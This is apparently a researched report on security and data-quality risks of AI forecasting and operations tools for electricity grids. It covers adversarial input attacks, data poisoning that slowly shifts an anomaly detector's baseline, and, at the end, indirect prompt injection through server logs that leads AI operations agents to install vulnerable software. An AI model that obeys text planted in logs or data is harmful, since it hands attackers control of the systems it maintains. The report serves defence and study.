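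On the 14-bus grid, an attacker who knew the layout and could shift temperatures by 5 °F (2.8 °C) caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Altering the forecast for a single bus caused shedding on more than 40 days. True forecasts caused no shedding. Attackers who chose buses at random did less damage but still caused shedding. The evidence from the 118-bus grid covers only one illustrative day, when false forecasts at five or ten buses led the operator to leave several generators off, which overloaded lines and cut off customers.

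These results show that a small change to a temperature input can cause a power shortage, but the percentages shouldn't be read as predictions for a real grid. The two IEEE grids had over one and a half times the generating capacity needed at the yearly peak, so they ran short because stations they needed were off. Neither simulation let the operator start another station or import power during the day. Real operators can often do both, and they update their forecasts as the day goes on. A 3% reserve on an 8,000 MW system is also only about 240 MW, far less than the 1,000 MW by which the attacks cut some forecasts.

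Both papers claim to be the first to evaluate the security of load forecasting, although the follow-up cites a 2018 benchmark of load forecasters under corrupted data. Their lasting contribution is tracing every step from an altered weather feed to a decision about which generators to run.

### How little an attacker needs to change

Altering every input at every moment takes a lot of access, so recent studies have looked for attacks that need less. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) uses the slope of a load forecast with respect to each input to find the few inputs where tampering changes the forecast most, and alters only those. It then traces how the error affects the plan for restoring a local grid after a blackout. If the forecast is too low, an operator who reconnects a neighbourhood can overload the equipment just as service returns.

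An attacker can also corrupt a forecast by altering inputs at only some time steps. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network as it forecast household electricity use one minute ahead. They assumed the attacker knew the model fully but had only limited recent data, reasoning that someone tampering with a live stream can't wait for the full history. Altering inputs in fewer than 10% of time steps raised error to as much as 2.42 times the baseline.

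That multiple covers only the minutes under attack. If 10% of minutes have 2.42 times the usual error and the rest are normal, the error over the whole period rises by about 22%. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say the attack strikes when the model is most confident, but their rule selects the moments with the widest prediction intervals, which normally indicate low confidence. Demand from a single home is also much more erratic than demand from a city, where the use of thousands of kettles and showers averages out. The study is therefore better evidence that timing matters than that an attacker could double the error of a regional forecast.

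Altered inputs can also distort the output of newer forecasters. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested time-series language models, which apply methods from large language models to sequences of numbers and can forecast a new series with little or no extra training. A published query-only attack called DGA badly distorted the models' electricity forecasts. On one data set, the squared gap between TimeLLM's forecasts from true and altered inputs was 83% as large as the forecast's own variation around its average. By the same measure, the changes to the inputs were larger, at 242%. A few nearly flat stretches of data can inflate such ratios, but on average these attacks do not look subtle.

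*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) also finds a trade-off between damage and visibility, in this case for electricity price forecasts, which factories use to move production into cheaper hours. More aggressive attacks caused larger errors but were easier to see in the data. The study sets the limit for a stealthy attack at an "attack rate" of 0.1, a judgement based on plots of the altered inputs.

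Attackers may do as much damage without access to a model's gradients as with it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that, on general forecasting benchmarks, attacks that didn't use the model's gradients caused at least 33% more error than a standard gradient-based attack. The gradient-based attack used a small step size, which may have weakened it. Still, keeping a model's weights secret is weak protection on its own.

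### Altered weather data

A demand forecaster usually gets its temperatures from someone else's weather model, so an attacker could tamper with the data at that earlier stage. Wind power shows how much the type of model matters. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) compared forecasts for individual wind farms with forecasts for the whole of Germany. They let the attacker change wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second.

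The wind-farm models were fairly robust. Altered inputs raised their average error from 12.90% of installed capacity to 15.30%. To make one of the models produce a chosen false forecast, the attacker needed changes about twenty times larger. Such changes would be obvious, and the altered wind speeds looked much like the weather that would produce that forecast.

The national model was far more accurate on true data, with an error of 5.24%, but under attack its error reached 46.18%. For each hour it forecast, it used five hourly maps of 8,500 grid cells each, or 42,500 wind speeds. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference, which fits the linear example. Random noise left the national model's error almost unchanged, at 5.22%, so an operator who tested it only with noisy data would not have found the weakness.

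AI weather models have even more inputs. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a global weather model from Google. GenCast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, made up of more than five million values on a global grid. Meteorologists produce that estimate through data assimilation, which combines satellite and other observations with an earlier forecast.

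The researchers tried to make GenCast forecast false extreme weather at each of 100 places chosen at random from the world's largest population centres. They added faint, carefully shaped noise across the whole estimate two days before the target date, limiting it to 0.25% of the typical difference between the short-term forecast and the assimilated estimate. On average, this added 24.6 °C to a temperature forecast, 30.7 metres per second to a wind speed forecast, or 221 mm of rain over twelve hours. About a third of the limit was enough to produce a false forecast of extreme heat or wind. The researchers could also hide real events. In tests on past weather, the altered forecast removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan in 2020 and moved the landfall of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 away from New Orleans.

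Imgrund and colleagues then tested whether a defender could detect the attacks, making the task unrealistically easy by assuming that the natural noise in the data was constant and exactly known. A statistical test for extra noise still caught only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. The researchers conclude that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust the data sources.

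That advice goes further than the experiment supports. The abstract describes the changes as affecting less than 0.1% of measurements and compares them to tampering with one satellite, but in the experiments the researchers limited the size of the noise and spread it over the whole grid. They also altered the assimilated estimate directly, whereas a real intruder would control raw observations, which assimilation blends with data from many other sources. The study doesn't show that one satellite could produce the exact pattern required. Imgrund and colleagues discuss this gap and argue that their limit is conservative. They also expect future AI models to take in raw observations directly, which would remove the obstacle.

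Other work suggests that it is possible to steer a weather forecast but harder to do so precisely. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also pushed AI forecasts towards chosen targets by slightly changing the starting conditions. *FABLE* (2025) examines attacks on specific places and finds that existing methods struggle to hit the target, leave other places unchanged and stay close to the original data all at once. The GenCast tests showed the same problem. When Imgrund and colleagues erased the eastern part of the 2006 European heat wave, the heat also vanished from neighbouring areas, and the forecast showed an implausible 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer.

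A grid operator should still take the possibility seriously. An attacker would need to change the predicted temperatures by only a few degrees to upset a demand forecast. The false weather forecast would come from the genuine weather company over the usual connection, so checking the sender would not expose it.

### Could someone do this to a working forecaster?

An attacker first needs access to the inputs, and some are far harder to reach than others. Chen and colleagues chose temperature because operators usually buy it from outside, so an intruder might reach it without entering the operator's network. Shi and colleagues assume instead that the attacker controls some smart meters. Corrupting the weather feed looks much easier, because a household meter can misreport a few kilowatts at most, and moving the district's 600 MW forecast by 36 MW would take thousands of meters.

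Attackers may find it harder to learn about the model. Chen and colleagues argue that query attacks are possible where companies sell forecasting as an online service, because a customer can submit inputs and see the results. Outsiders can't do this when an operator runs its own model. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries, which is few for a black-box attack, would take about 500 days against a weather system that produces a forecast every twelve hours. Their own attack needed the model's weights, but many leading developers of AI weather models have published theirs.

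The false data also have to be consistent over time. A forecaster that uses the last 24 hours of temperatures will use the same 3 pm reading in successive forecasts. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), earlier attacks often ignored this and calculated a new change for each forecast. The 3 pm reading might then have to be 6 °C at 4 pm and 8 °C at 5 pm, but a database holds only one value for it. The paper shows that attacks still work when each reading has a single false value across all forecasts.

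Comparing readings from neighbouring stations would probably catch a 3 °C change at one station, which shifts the district forecast by 15 MW. It would miss the same change at all three, which shifts the forecast by 36 MW, because their readings would still agree. A second weather provider might expose that attack. Attackers can also design false measurements of the grid itself that pass checks based on the laws of physics.

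Chen and colleagues say the altered temperatures still looked similar enough to escape inspection, but they did not test them on control room operators. For the district, an error of 36 MW is 6% of demand, compared with average errors under 2% in the Swiss study on clean data. An experienced forecaster might well question a forecast that far off on a quiet day, but might not when a cold front is arriving and every forecast is moving, and an attacker can choose which day to strike.

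A capable attacker may also have more direct options. Shi and colleagues mention Industroyer, malware that caused a blackout in 2016 by sending commands through the equipment's own protocols. An attacker who can open circuit breakers has little reason to corrupt a forecast. Doing so makes more sense for one who can reach a weather feed but not the control network, or who wants the damage to look like a mistake.

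The studies described here are all experiments on recorded or simulated data, and none contains a confirmed attack on a forecasting system in operational use. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) briefly mentions a 2018 incident at a load forecasting company, but an incident at a supplier does not show that anyone altered a forecast. A lack of known cases would also be weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because a careful attack can look like an ordinary bad forecast.

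### Training a forecaster to resist

Developers can prepare a model for these attacks by including them in its training, a method known as adversarial or robust training. At each round, a program searches for the most harmful allowed change to the training inputs, and the model then learns to forecast correctly despite it. In symbols, the developers choose the model's weights *θ* to solve

minimise over *θ* the average of [ max over |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* of the error of *f*_θ(*x* + *δ*) ]

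Heinrich and colleagues provide the clearest measurements. All figures are average errors as a percentage of installed wind capacity.

| Model and training | True data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All Germany, ordinary | 5.24% | 46.18% |
| All Germany, robust | 6.22% | 7.77% |
| Single wind farms, ordinary | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| Single wind farms, robust | 13.24% | 14.99% |

Robust training made the national model far more resistant to attack, but it also raised the model's error by almost a fifth when there was no attack. It hardly helped the wind-farm models, because they had little weakness to begin with.

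Robust training that makes the district forecaster less sensitive to altered temperature readings also makes it respond less to real cold. Suppose the training cuts its weights from 5, 4 and 3 MW per degree to 4, 3 and 3. The worst 3 °C attack now moves the forecast by 30 MW, which the reserve just covers. But demand in the district really rises by 12 MW for each degree of cold, and the new model adds only 10. When the weather turns 5 °C colder everywhere, it will forecast 10 MW too little.

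Whether robust training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen, which nobody knows. If harm were proportional to error, the German figures imply that robust training would be worthwhile once attacks affected about 2.5% of hours, or 218 hours a year. But large errors do disproportionate harm because they exceed the reserve. If harm grew with the square of the error, the break-even point would fall to around 0.5% of hours, or 47 a year, and it might be lower still if one successful attack could cause a blackout. An operator with a large reserve and a trusted weather feed could reasonably decline robust training, but one that relies on high-dimensional weather maps from outside has a much better reason to use it.

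The German result may also be unusually favourable. On general forecasting benchmarks, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* reports that a form of robust training reduced error under attack by at most 10%. Heinrich and colleagues tested their robust models against changes no larger than those used in training, and a few targeted attacks still succeeded. An attacker who risked a larger change might succeed more often.

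Imgrund and colleagues think robust training may take too much computing power for the largest weather models. Shi and colleagues say the same of time-series language models and add that such training can overfit to known attacks, so they leave the forecasting model unchanged and screen its inputs. A separate program flags suspicious stretches of data, and another smooths them, using a similar stretch from the same customer's past as a guide. In their tests, this brought TimeLLM's forecasts 39% to 89% closer to the forecasts from true data, but TimesFM's only 9% to 45% closer.

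Repair worked worst during rare events. The program found a suitable past example for only 55% of the stretches it flagged and used a simple forecast for the rest. Across rare events, repair removed 29% of the distortion in the inputs and made almost one in ten of the repaired forecasts worse. Operators have the least spare capacity during these events. On the coldest evening in ten years, true readings also look abnormal, and a program that adjusts them towards those of an ordinary winter evening would lower the forecast, as an attacker would want.

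## What happens when live data are faulty or the tool keeps learning from them?

Faulty live data can cause forecasting errors even without an attacker. In the earlier hypothetical, the regional forecaster uses three stations. One evening, the temperatures there are 4, 7 and 10 °C, the mean is 7 °C, and the correct forecast is 1,000 MW. The model adds 20 MW for each degree the mean falls. This example also assumes that the forecast shifts by half of any change in yesterday's load at the same hour. The table shows how six ordinary faults would affect the forecast.

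| Fault | What reaches the model | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stale feed | All three stations repeat readings from three hours ago, when each was 3 °C warmer | 940 MW |
| Changed unit | The middle station sends 44.6 °F, which the program takes for Celsius | 749 MW |
| Shifted clock | Yesterday's load comes from an hour too early, when demand was 80 MW lower | 960 MW |
| Duplicated row | The warmest station counts twice in the average | 985 MW |
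| Missing sensor | The coldest station drops out of the average | 970 MW |
| Mismatch between training and use | Developers trained the model on hourly averages, but the live program takes the reading at the start of the hour, when it was 0.75 °C warmer | 985 MW |

Control-room staff would probably notice a forecast of 749 MW at once, whereas 985 MW looks like an ordinary forecasting error. The weather also affects how easy a fault is to notice. For example, −10 °C is 14 °F, and 14 is also a believable Celsius reading. If all three stations are at −10 °C and one reports in Fahrenheit, the mean rises to −2 °C and the forecast drops by 160 MW, on a night when demand is very high.

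The effect of a missing sensor reading depends on how a programmer chose to handle gaps. If the software leaves the coldest station out, the forecast is 30 MW too low. If it fills the gap with a zero, that counts as a reading of 0 °C, and the forecast is 27 MW too high.

In a mismatch between training and use, every reading is correct and both programs work as intended. The forecast will be too low on evenings when the air is cooling and too high on mornings when it is warming, so the errors partly cancel in a daily average. Mismatches often arise because developers write one program to prepare historical records and another to prepare live data. Using the same code for both prevents many of them. Operators can also save the live model's inputs and compare them the next day with values recalculated from the historian.

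Energy data can easily contain such faults. The UK government's *Data for AI in the energy system* (2026) describes network records spread across several companies in inconsistent formats, and operational data that companies archived after system upgrades. Participants in the July 2026 exercise summarised in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) warned that AI can amplify the effect of poor data. They were discussing investment decisions, but the warning applies at least as much to a forecast that someone acts on within the hour.

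### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare (2025) describes how duplicated rows in a machine-learning system's data took down much of its network. The company's servers sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking hostile traffic. Its Bot Management product uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. Every five minutes, a database query rebuilt the file that lists the model's features. The company sent each new version to its whole network within minutes because bot operators change tactics quickly.

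At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query listed the columns of a particular table but did not specify which database to look in. This had done no harm while the query had access to only one database. The change gave it access to a second one, which held the underlying copies of the same tables, so it listed columns more than once. The engineers had not changed the query or the model.

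The software that read the file reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so that the model used. Cloudflare reports that the number of rows more than doubled and that the file exceeded the limit, but doubling 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference. The software checked the limit, but its programmers had not provided for a file that failed the check, so the software crashed and visitors saw error pages.

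Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who had chosen to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. A grid operator should worry more about this kind of failure, because a forecast calculated from zeros can look normal, while staff soon notice a missing one.

The fault also looked like an attack, and the team suspected that someone was flooding the network with traffic. Engineers were updating the database cluster in stages, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. The company's status page, which another provider hosts, also happened to go down at the same time.

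According to the timeline, the first errors appeared at 11:28 and an automated test caught them at 11:31. Engineers first worked on a storage service that was failing because of the crash, and at 13:05 they eased part of the problem by routing two services around the failing software. By 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors, they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files and confirmed that an old version worked. They then sent out the old version, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again. The remaining services had recovered by 17:06.

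Cloudflare said that day that it planned to check files from its own systems as strictly as files from customers, add more switches for turning features off everywhere at once, stop error reports from using up computing power, and review how its other traffic-handling modules deal with errors. It still had another outage on 5 December, according to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company.

The 200-feature limit was a good test of the data, but it ran on every machine only after the file had spread, and failing it caused a crash. If the company had counted the rows before sending the file out, and kept the previous version when the count looked wrong, the bot scores would have been slightly out of date, but most customers probably wouldn't have noticed.

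### Rules for incoming data

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) made an early case for checking data automatically before a model uses them. It argued that input errors can cancel out any gain from a better algorithm, and that developers should treat data as a production asset as important as the algorithm. Engineers write down what acceptable data look like, and a program compares each new batch with that description. The rules for the invented forecaster's temperatures might look like this.

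| Rule | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The value is a number, with °C declared as its unit | An error message in place of a reading | A Fahrenheit value labelled °C |
| It lies between −25 and 40 °C | 44.6 from a station sending Fahrenheit | 14 from the same station on a −10 °C night |
| It is within 3 °C of the reading an hour ago | A sudden switch of units | A frozen sensor |
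| Each station appears exactly once | A missing or duplicated station | A zero that fills a gap |
| The station took it in the last 15 minutes | A stale feed | Old readings that other software has stamped with the current time |

Rules work better together. The reading of 14 passes the range test, but the jump from −10 fails the hourly test. But if the program restarts with no earlier reading to compare, it will accept 14, and every later Fahrenheit value will look consistent with it.

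None of these rules would catch the shifted clock or the mismatch between training and use. Yesterday's load at 5 pm is a real load of a sensible size, but it is in the wrong place in the calculation. Statistical tests on whole batches of data and comparisons with independent measurements can find some of these errors.

Strict rules also produce false alarms. Five rules applied to three stations every hour make 131,400 checks a year. If one check in a thousand raises an alarm over good data, staff will get about 131 false alarms. If there are also ten real faults and the rules catch them all, only about 7% of the alarms will be real. In a case study at a large technology company, the method in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) made the share of alarms that were real 2.1 times as high, on average, as an earlier method had. The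 same improvement would take the invented operator from 7% to about 15%, which still leaves almost six false alarms for every real one.

A rule can also discard the data an operator most needs. On a record night of −26 °C, correct readings fail the range test. If the software deletes them, the forecaster runs without them that night, and the records developers use to retrain the model will include no such night. CISA and its partners note that data on rare, safety-related conditions are hard to capture and that collecting them takes the knowledge of people who run the plant. Setting a failed reading aside for a person to review is safer than deleting it.

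### When the world changes

Data can pass every rule and still mislead the model because the world has changed. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on cyberattacks in network traffic, distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, familiar conditions become more or less common. For example, a harsh winter has more −3 °C nights than the training data, but people respond to each one as before. In concept drift, behaviour changes under the same conditions, as with the heat pumps that added 60 MW to demand on a 7 °C evening.

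The paper describes concept drift as both more damaging and harder to observe, because the inputs can look the same as before. This is a bigger problem for an anomaly detector than for a demand forecaster, whose errors soon show up in meter readings.

CISA and its partners list drift among the risks of AI in operational technology and name changes to production processes as a cause, but they give no figures for how much accuracy operators lose. The loss depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose heat pumps add 2.5 MW a month to demand on a 7 °C evening. A model trained on the last twelve months of data will fit demand as it stood about six months ago, so its forecasts for such an evening will be about 15 MW too low when training ends and 45 MW too low a year later.

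Retraining every month on the latest twelve months of data would keep the error between about 15 and 18 MW. Using only the latest three months would cut it to about 4 MW at each retraining, but the training data for a model retrained in August would then include no winter evenings. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) describes other ways to update a model. Developers can adjust the existing model a little with each new batch instead of starting again, or use continual learning, which is meant to add new knowledge without losing the old. When people have labelled few of the new examples, some systems generate the missing labels themselves, which risks teaching the model its own mistakes.

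### How updates let an attacker in

When a model learns from recent data, anyone who can alter that data can change the model. This attack, called data poisoning, does longer-lasting harm than the altered inputs in the 2019 load-forecasting studies. An altered input spoils the forecasts that use it, while a poisoned model keeps making bad forecasts from correct inputs after the attack ends.

Consider an anomaly detector that watches the oil temperature of a transformer. It keeps a baseline *b* of what is normal and, after each reading *x*, moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards it:

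*b* ← *b* + 0.1(*x* − *b*)

The detector raises an alarm only if a reading differs from the baseline by more than 5 °C. An attacker who can alter the readings makes each one 4.9 °C higher than the current baseline. No alarm sounds, and each reading raises the baseline by 0.49 °C, a tenth of the difference. After 100 hourly readings, or just over four days, the baseline has risen by 49 °C. If it started at 60 °C, the detector now accepts 109 °C as normal.

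The attacker has to keep raising the readings, because holding them at 64.9 °C would bring the baseline up only to 64.9 °C. The changes also have to be in the same direction. If each reading were 4.9 °C above or below the baseline at random, the typical shift after 100 steps would be about 4.9 °C, a tenth of the shift from steady increases. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attacks similarly, by how often the attacker acts, how large each change is, and whether the changes share a consistent shift. The attack on the transformer is frequent, small and consistent. A real fault can have the same pattern, so a transformer that overheats slowly enough may never set off the alarm.

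A slower baseline is harder for an attacker to shift. If it moves by a hundredth of the difference instead of a tenth, the same attack shifts it by only 4.9 °C in 100 steps. But it also follows real changes more slowly, taking about 69 readings instead of about seven to get halfway to a new normal level.

Load forecasting models can also be poisoned. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* simulates attackers who raise or lower a random share of past load values by a set percentage, and notes that models trained on inflated loads tend to overestimate demand. If a model predicts average demand and an attacker raises 20% of the values by 30%, the average rises by 6%, and a 1,000 MW forecast becomes about 1,060 MW. Lowering the values would be more dangerous, because low forecasts cause shortages.

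A careful attacker would change only a small part of the record. If freezing hours make up 2% of the year, cutting the recorded load by 10% in those hours lowers the yearly average by about 0.2%. The retrained model would still score well over the whole year, but if it is flexible enough to treat freezing weather separately, its load forecasts could be about 10% too low during freezing hours.

Poisoning may do a different kind of harm where a model directly sets the output of each power station. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) study such models in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* and judge the solutions by whether they are feasible as well as by how close they are to optimal. An infeasible schedule could, for example, overload a power line.

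### What the experiments found

In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much one bad batch can damage a model that learns continually. They trained an image classifier on 100 kinds of object in six batches, the first with 50 kinds and the others with ten each. The classifier kept no images from earlier batches. In the fourth batch, the researchers applied a single distortion, such as blur, to every image of five of the ten kinds, which altered 5% of all the training images.

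The classifier's final accuracy fell from 48.8% to 39.9%. Much of the loss was on images the attacker had not altered. Accuracy on the kinds of object learned after the attack fell from 69.7% to 62.3%. When the researchers trained a classifier on all the images at once, the same distortion cut accuracy from 68.1% to 62.6%, and almost all of that loss was on the kinds of object whose images had been altered.

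The attacker in this experiment needed almost complete control of part of one batch, but no access to the model or to any other batch. Altering 4% of the images instead of 5%, which left a fifth of the images of the affected kinds clean, did much less damage. An intruder who controls one weather feed for a month might have that much control, but one who controls a few household meters would not.

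A simple check on the new batch did not reveal the attack. Developers commonly hold back part of their new data to test the updated model, but here the held-back data would carry the same distortion, so the model scored reasonably well on them. A grid operator who tests a retrained forecaster on last month's records has the same problem if someone altered those records.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, by contrast describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning. It lists gradual poisoning over several rounds of learning as a subject for future research. Both positions can be right, because later clean data may dilute a few bad records, while a model that learns from a bad batch alone has no older data to offset it. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is less useful against methods that store old, clean examples. A grid operator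 who keeps years of load records and retrains on all of them is therefore less exposed than their classifier was. The size of the damage in their tests shouldn't be applied to demand forecasting, which is a very different task from recognising images in separate batches.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, are closer to forecasting in one way, because their models predict numbers. They used four data sets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances. Their attacker adds false records *P* to the clean training data *D* and solves two problems, one inside the other:

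maximise over *P* the error of the model *w*\*, where *w*\* is the model that best fits *D* and *P* together

They then gave the attacker a second goal, avoiding detection. A setting called *α* controls the balance between the two goals. At 1, only damage counts, and near 0, avoiding detection matters most.

Many common defences fit a model, discard the records it explains worst, and fit it again. This works when the false records are few and extreme. When the attacker placed them close to the genuine ones (*α* = 0.1), most of the defences the researchers tested made the model worse than no defence at all. With enough false records, the fitted model moves towards them, and the genuine records then have the larger errors. On a grid, a defence like this might discard the true readings from a cold snap and keep the attacker's.

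The researchers also propose a filter, BayesClean, which discards records that fall outside the model's range of uncertainty. It beat most of the other filters when more than 20% to 30% of the records were false. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically control that much sensor data, because operators buy sensors from a few suppliers and one vulnerability can expose many devices. Their attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, so one who also knew the defence might do better. They also shuffled their data to remove any drift. Filtering live data is harder, because genuine new data may differ from the old.

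### Keeping bad data out of the next update

An operator can wait before letting the tool learn from new data. Holding records in quarantine for 30 days gives time for late corrections to arrive, for a technician to report a broken thermometer, or for the security team to discover an intruder. The case for waiting rests more on reasoning than on experiments, but the loss of accuracy is easy to estimate. With heat pumps adding 2.5 MW a month, a 30-day delay makes the retrained forecaster about 2.5 MW less accurate on a 7 °C evening. That is small compared with the 60 MW by which one altered station can lower the forecast. The delay helps only if somebody examines the data in the meantime. Checking their signatures is not enough, because it would show only that the data had not changed since the device signed them.

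Deciding which records are clean can be circular. *METANOIA* (2025) makes this point about software that detects intruders on computers. The paper tried to deal with drift by letting these detectors keep learning, and reports that simply adding this ability weakens their detection. Some methods retrain the detector on selected older data, but if it could already tell which of those data were malicious, it would have little left to learn. The operator therefore needs some evidence about the data that does not come from the model being trained.

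A fixed reference set is a collection of records that people have checked independently and that no automatic process can change. In tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, a defence that used a small trusted set performed well on every data set except house prices. For the forecaster, the set should include plenty of freezing evenings, scored separately, because a yearly average could mask an attack on 2% of hours.

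But reference sets go out of date. Once heat pumps have spread, a correctly retrained model will forecast 1,060 MW for a 7 °C evening, while the old reference set records 1,000 MW. If the operator rejects every update that scores worse on the set, it will reject the accurate model and keep the outdated one. When an update scores poorly, someone should look for a cause, such as heat-pump sales, and the operator should periodically add newly checked records to the set.

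Requiring approval before each update gives a person the chance to do this. The reviewer can run the old and new models on the same standard evenings and ask for an explanation of any large change. Using the last thoroughly checked version as the old model keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed. If reviewers instead compared each monthly update with the one before and accepted any drop of up to 1% in the forecast for a freezing evening, an attacker could lower that forecast by more than 11% over twelve updates without breaking the rule, just as the false readings gradually moved the transformer's baseline. Similarly, if the transformer's detector also raised an alarm whenever the baseline moved more than 10 °C from an approved value, the attack would trigger it at the 21st reading.

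When a bad update gets through anyway, the operator can roll back to an earlier version. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore from a backup. Pawlak and colleagues built rollback into their defence, which saves the model before each batch, tests the updated model for signs of poisoning, and, if the test is positive, restores the saved version and skips the batch. The test caught 80% of attacks that distorted a whole batch and 60% of those that distorted half of one.

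Those detection rates came with many false alarms. For the attacks on half a batch, the test was correct 86.2% of the time. But 92% of the batches were clean, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been correct 92% of the time. The figures imply about two false alarms for each attack caught. That may be acceptable if a false alarm takes a few hours of a reviewer's time. But the test would be a poor basis for discarding data automatically, since the strangest-looking batches may be the ones that record a real change.

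Rollback also requires knowing how far back to go. After a slow attack, the most recent hundred versions may all be partly corrupted. Restoring a forecaster from a year ago removes a year of poisoning, but it also brings back the 30 MW error that drift causes on a 7 °C evening. The operator must also remove the false records, or the next retraining will corrupt the model again. It therefore helps to store each model version with the data and feature program that produced it.

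The simplest protection is to update less often. As Pawlak and colleagues observe, poisoned data cannot affect a model that doesn't change. Cloudflare had a good reason to refresh its file every few minutes, because the bots it was trying to catch change quickly, but no person could approve updates at that pace. Heat pumps spread over years, so an operator whose forecaster loses 2.5 MW a month has little to gain from hourly updates and has time to have someone check each one.

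## What new risks arise when a language model reads logs, alerts and messages?

An attacker who alters the numbers fed to a demand forecaster can only push its forecast up or down, but one who gets the right text in front of a language model may be able to change the task the model carries out. If the model can also search files or run commands, the attacker gains some use of those abilities without logging in.

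In a prompt injection attack, someone puts malicious instructions in the prompt, which is all the text a model receives before it answers. In a direct injection, the user types the instructions. In an indirect injection, an attacker leaves them in an email, web page or log that the model reads while working for an honest user, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the operator's systems.

### Why the model confuses data with instructions

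A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents for the task as one sequence of text, and it generates its answer by predicting the text that follows, one piece at a time. Developers can put labels around a document and train the model to ignore commands between them. But the labels are also text, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training.

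Databases have a similar weakness. An attacker could type part of a database command into a web form, and a badly written program would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so the database treats the contents only as data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that strict format checks don't work as well for language models, because ordinary language has no fixed format.

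An agent often can't tell from the wording alone whether an instruction in its data is legitimate. Suppose an agent summarising maintenance notes reads "Replace the fuse in bay 4". The line might be a technician's advice, which the agent should pass on, or an intruder might have added it to get a working fuse removed. To tell the difference, the agent needs to know who wrote the line, and a plain-text note may not record that.

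Outsiders can also write in more places than an operator might expect. Customers describe power cuts in their own words, suppliers send emails and contractors fill in tickets. Less obviously, outsiders' text can end up in logs. Logs are meant to help engineers find faults, so when a request fails, they often record what the sender typed, such as a username or the address of a missing page.

### From a web request to a harmful repair

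Suppose the invented grid operator has a website where households join the scheme that pays them to delay their washing and car charging. An AI agent looks after the web servers. An attack could go like this:

1. An outsider asks the website for pages that don't exist. The requests include a false explanation for the resulting errors and a suggested repair.
2. The web server rejects the requests and records them in its log, along with the outsider's text.
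3. The number of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the log, finds an explanation that fits the errors and accepts it.
5. The agent proposes the repair, which is to install an older version of a program. If it has permission, it installs the program itself.
6. The older version has a known security flaw, and the outsider uses it to break in.

A check for unauthorised changes to the log would find nothing wrong, because the server did receive those requests and recorded them correctly. The attack starts far from the grid's controls, but it could still affect the demand forecast. Once inside, the outsider could alter the record of which evenings households received payments, and the operator needs that record to retrain the forecaster correctly.

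### The 2025 study of IT operations agents

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on test systems in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2025). AIOps, or AI for IT operations, means using AI to find and fix faults in computer systems. Cisco has deployed an AIOps tool that administrators can question about system performance, and some tools apply fixes automatically, according to Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025).

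The researchers tested three applications from an existing benchmark (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service). They ran two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, go back to a vulnerable version of a program, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each combination of application, agent, model and attacker goal five times, for a total of 180 trials. The attacker had no inside knowledge or special access. An automated program explored each application's public pages, sent faulty requests containing the false diagnosis, and caused enough errors to trigger an alert (just over 100 in a minute).

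The agents proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of trials. The rate was 97% on the social network and 82% on the hotel service, where the attacker's text could get into the records only as part of a web address, which garbled it. The attack worked less often on GPT-4.1 (84%) than on GPT-4o (96%). In a smaller test where the agents inspected the systems on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert, the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs.

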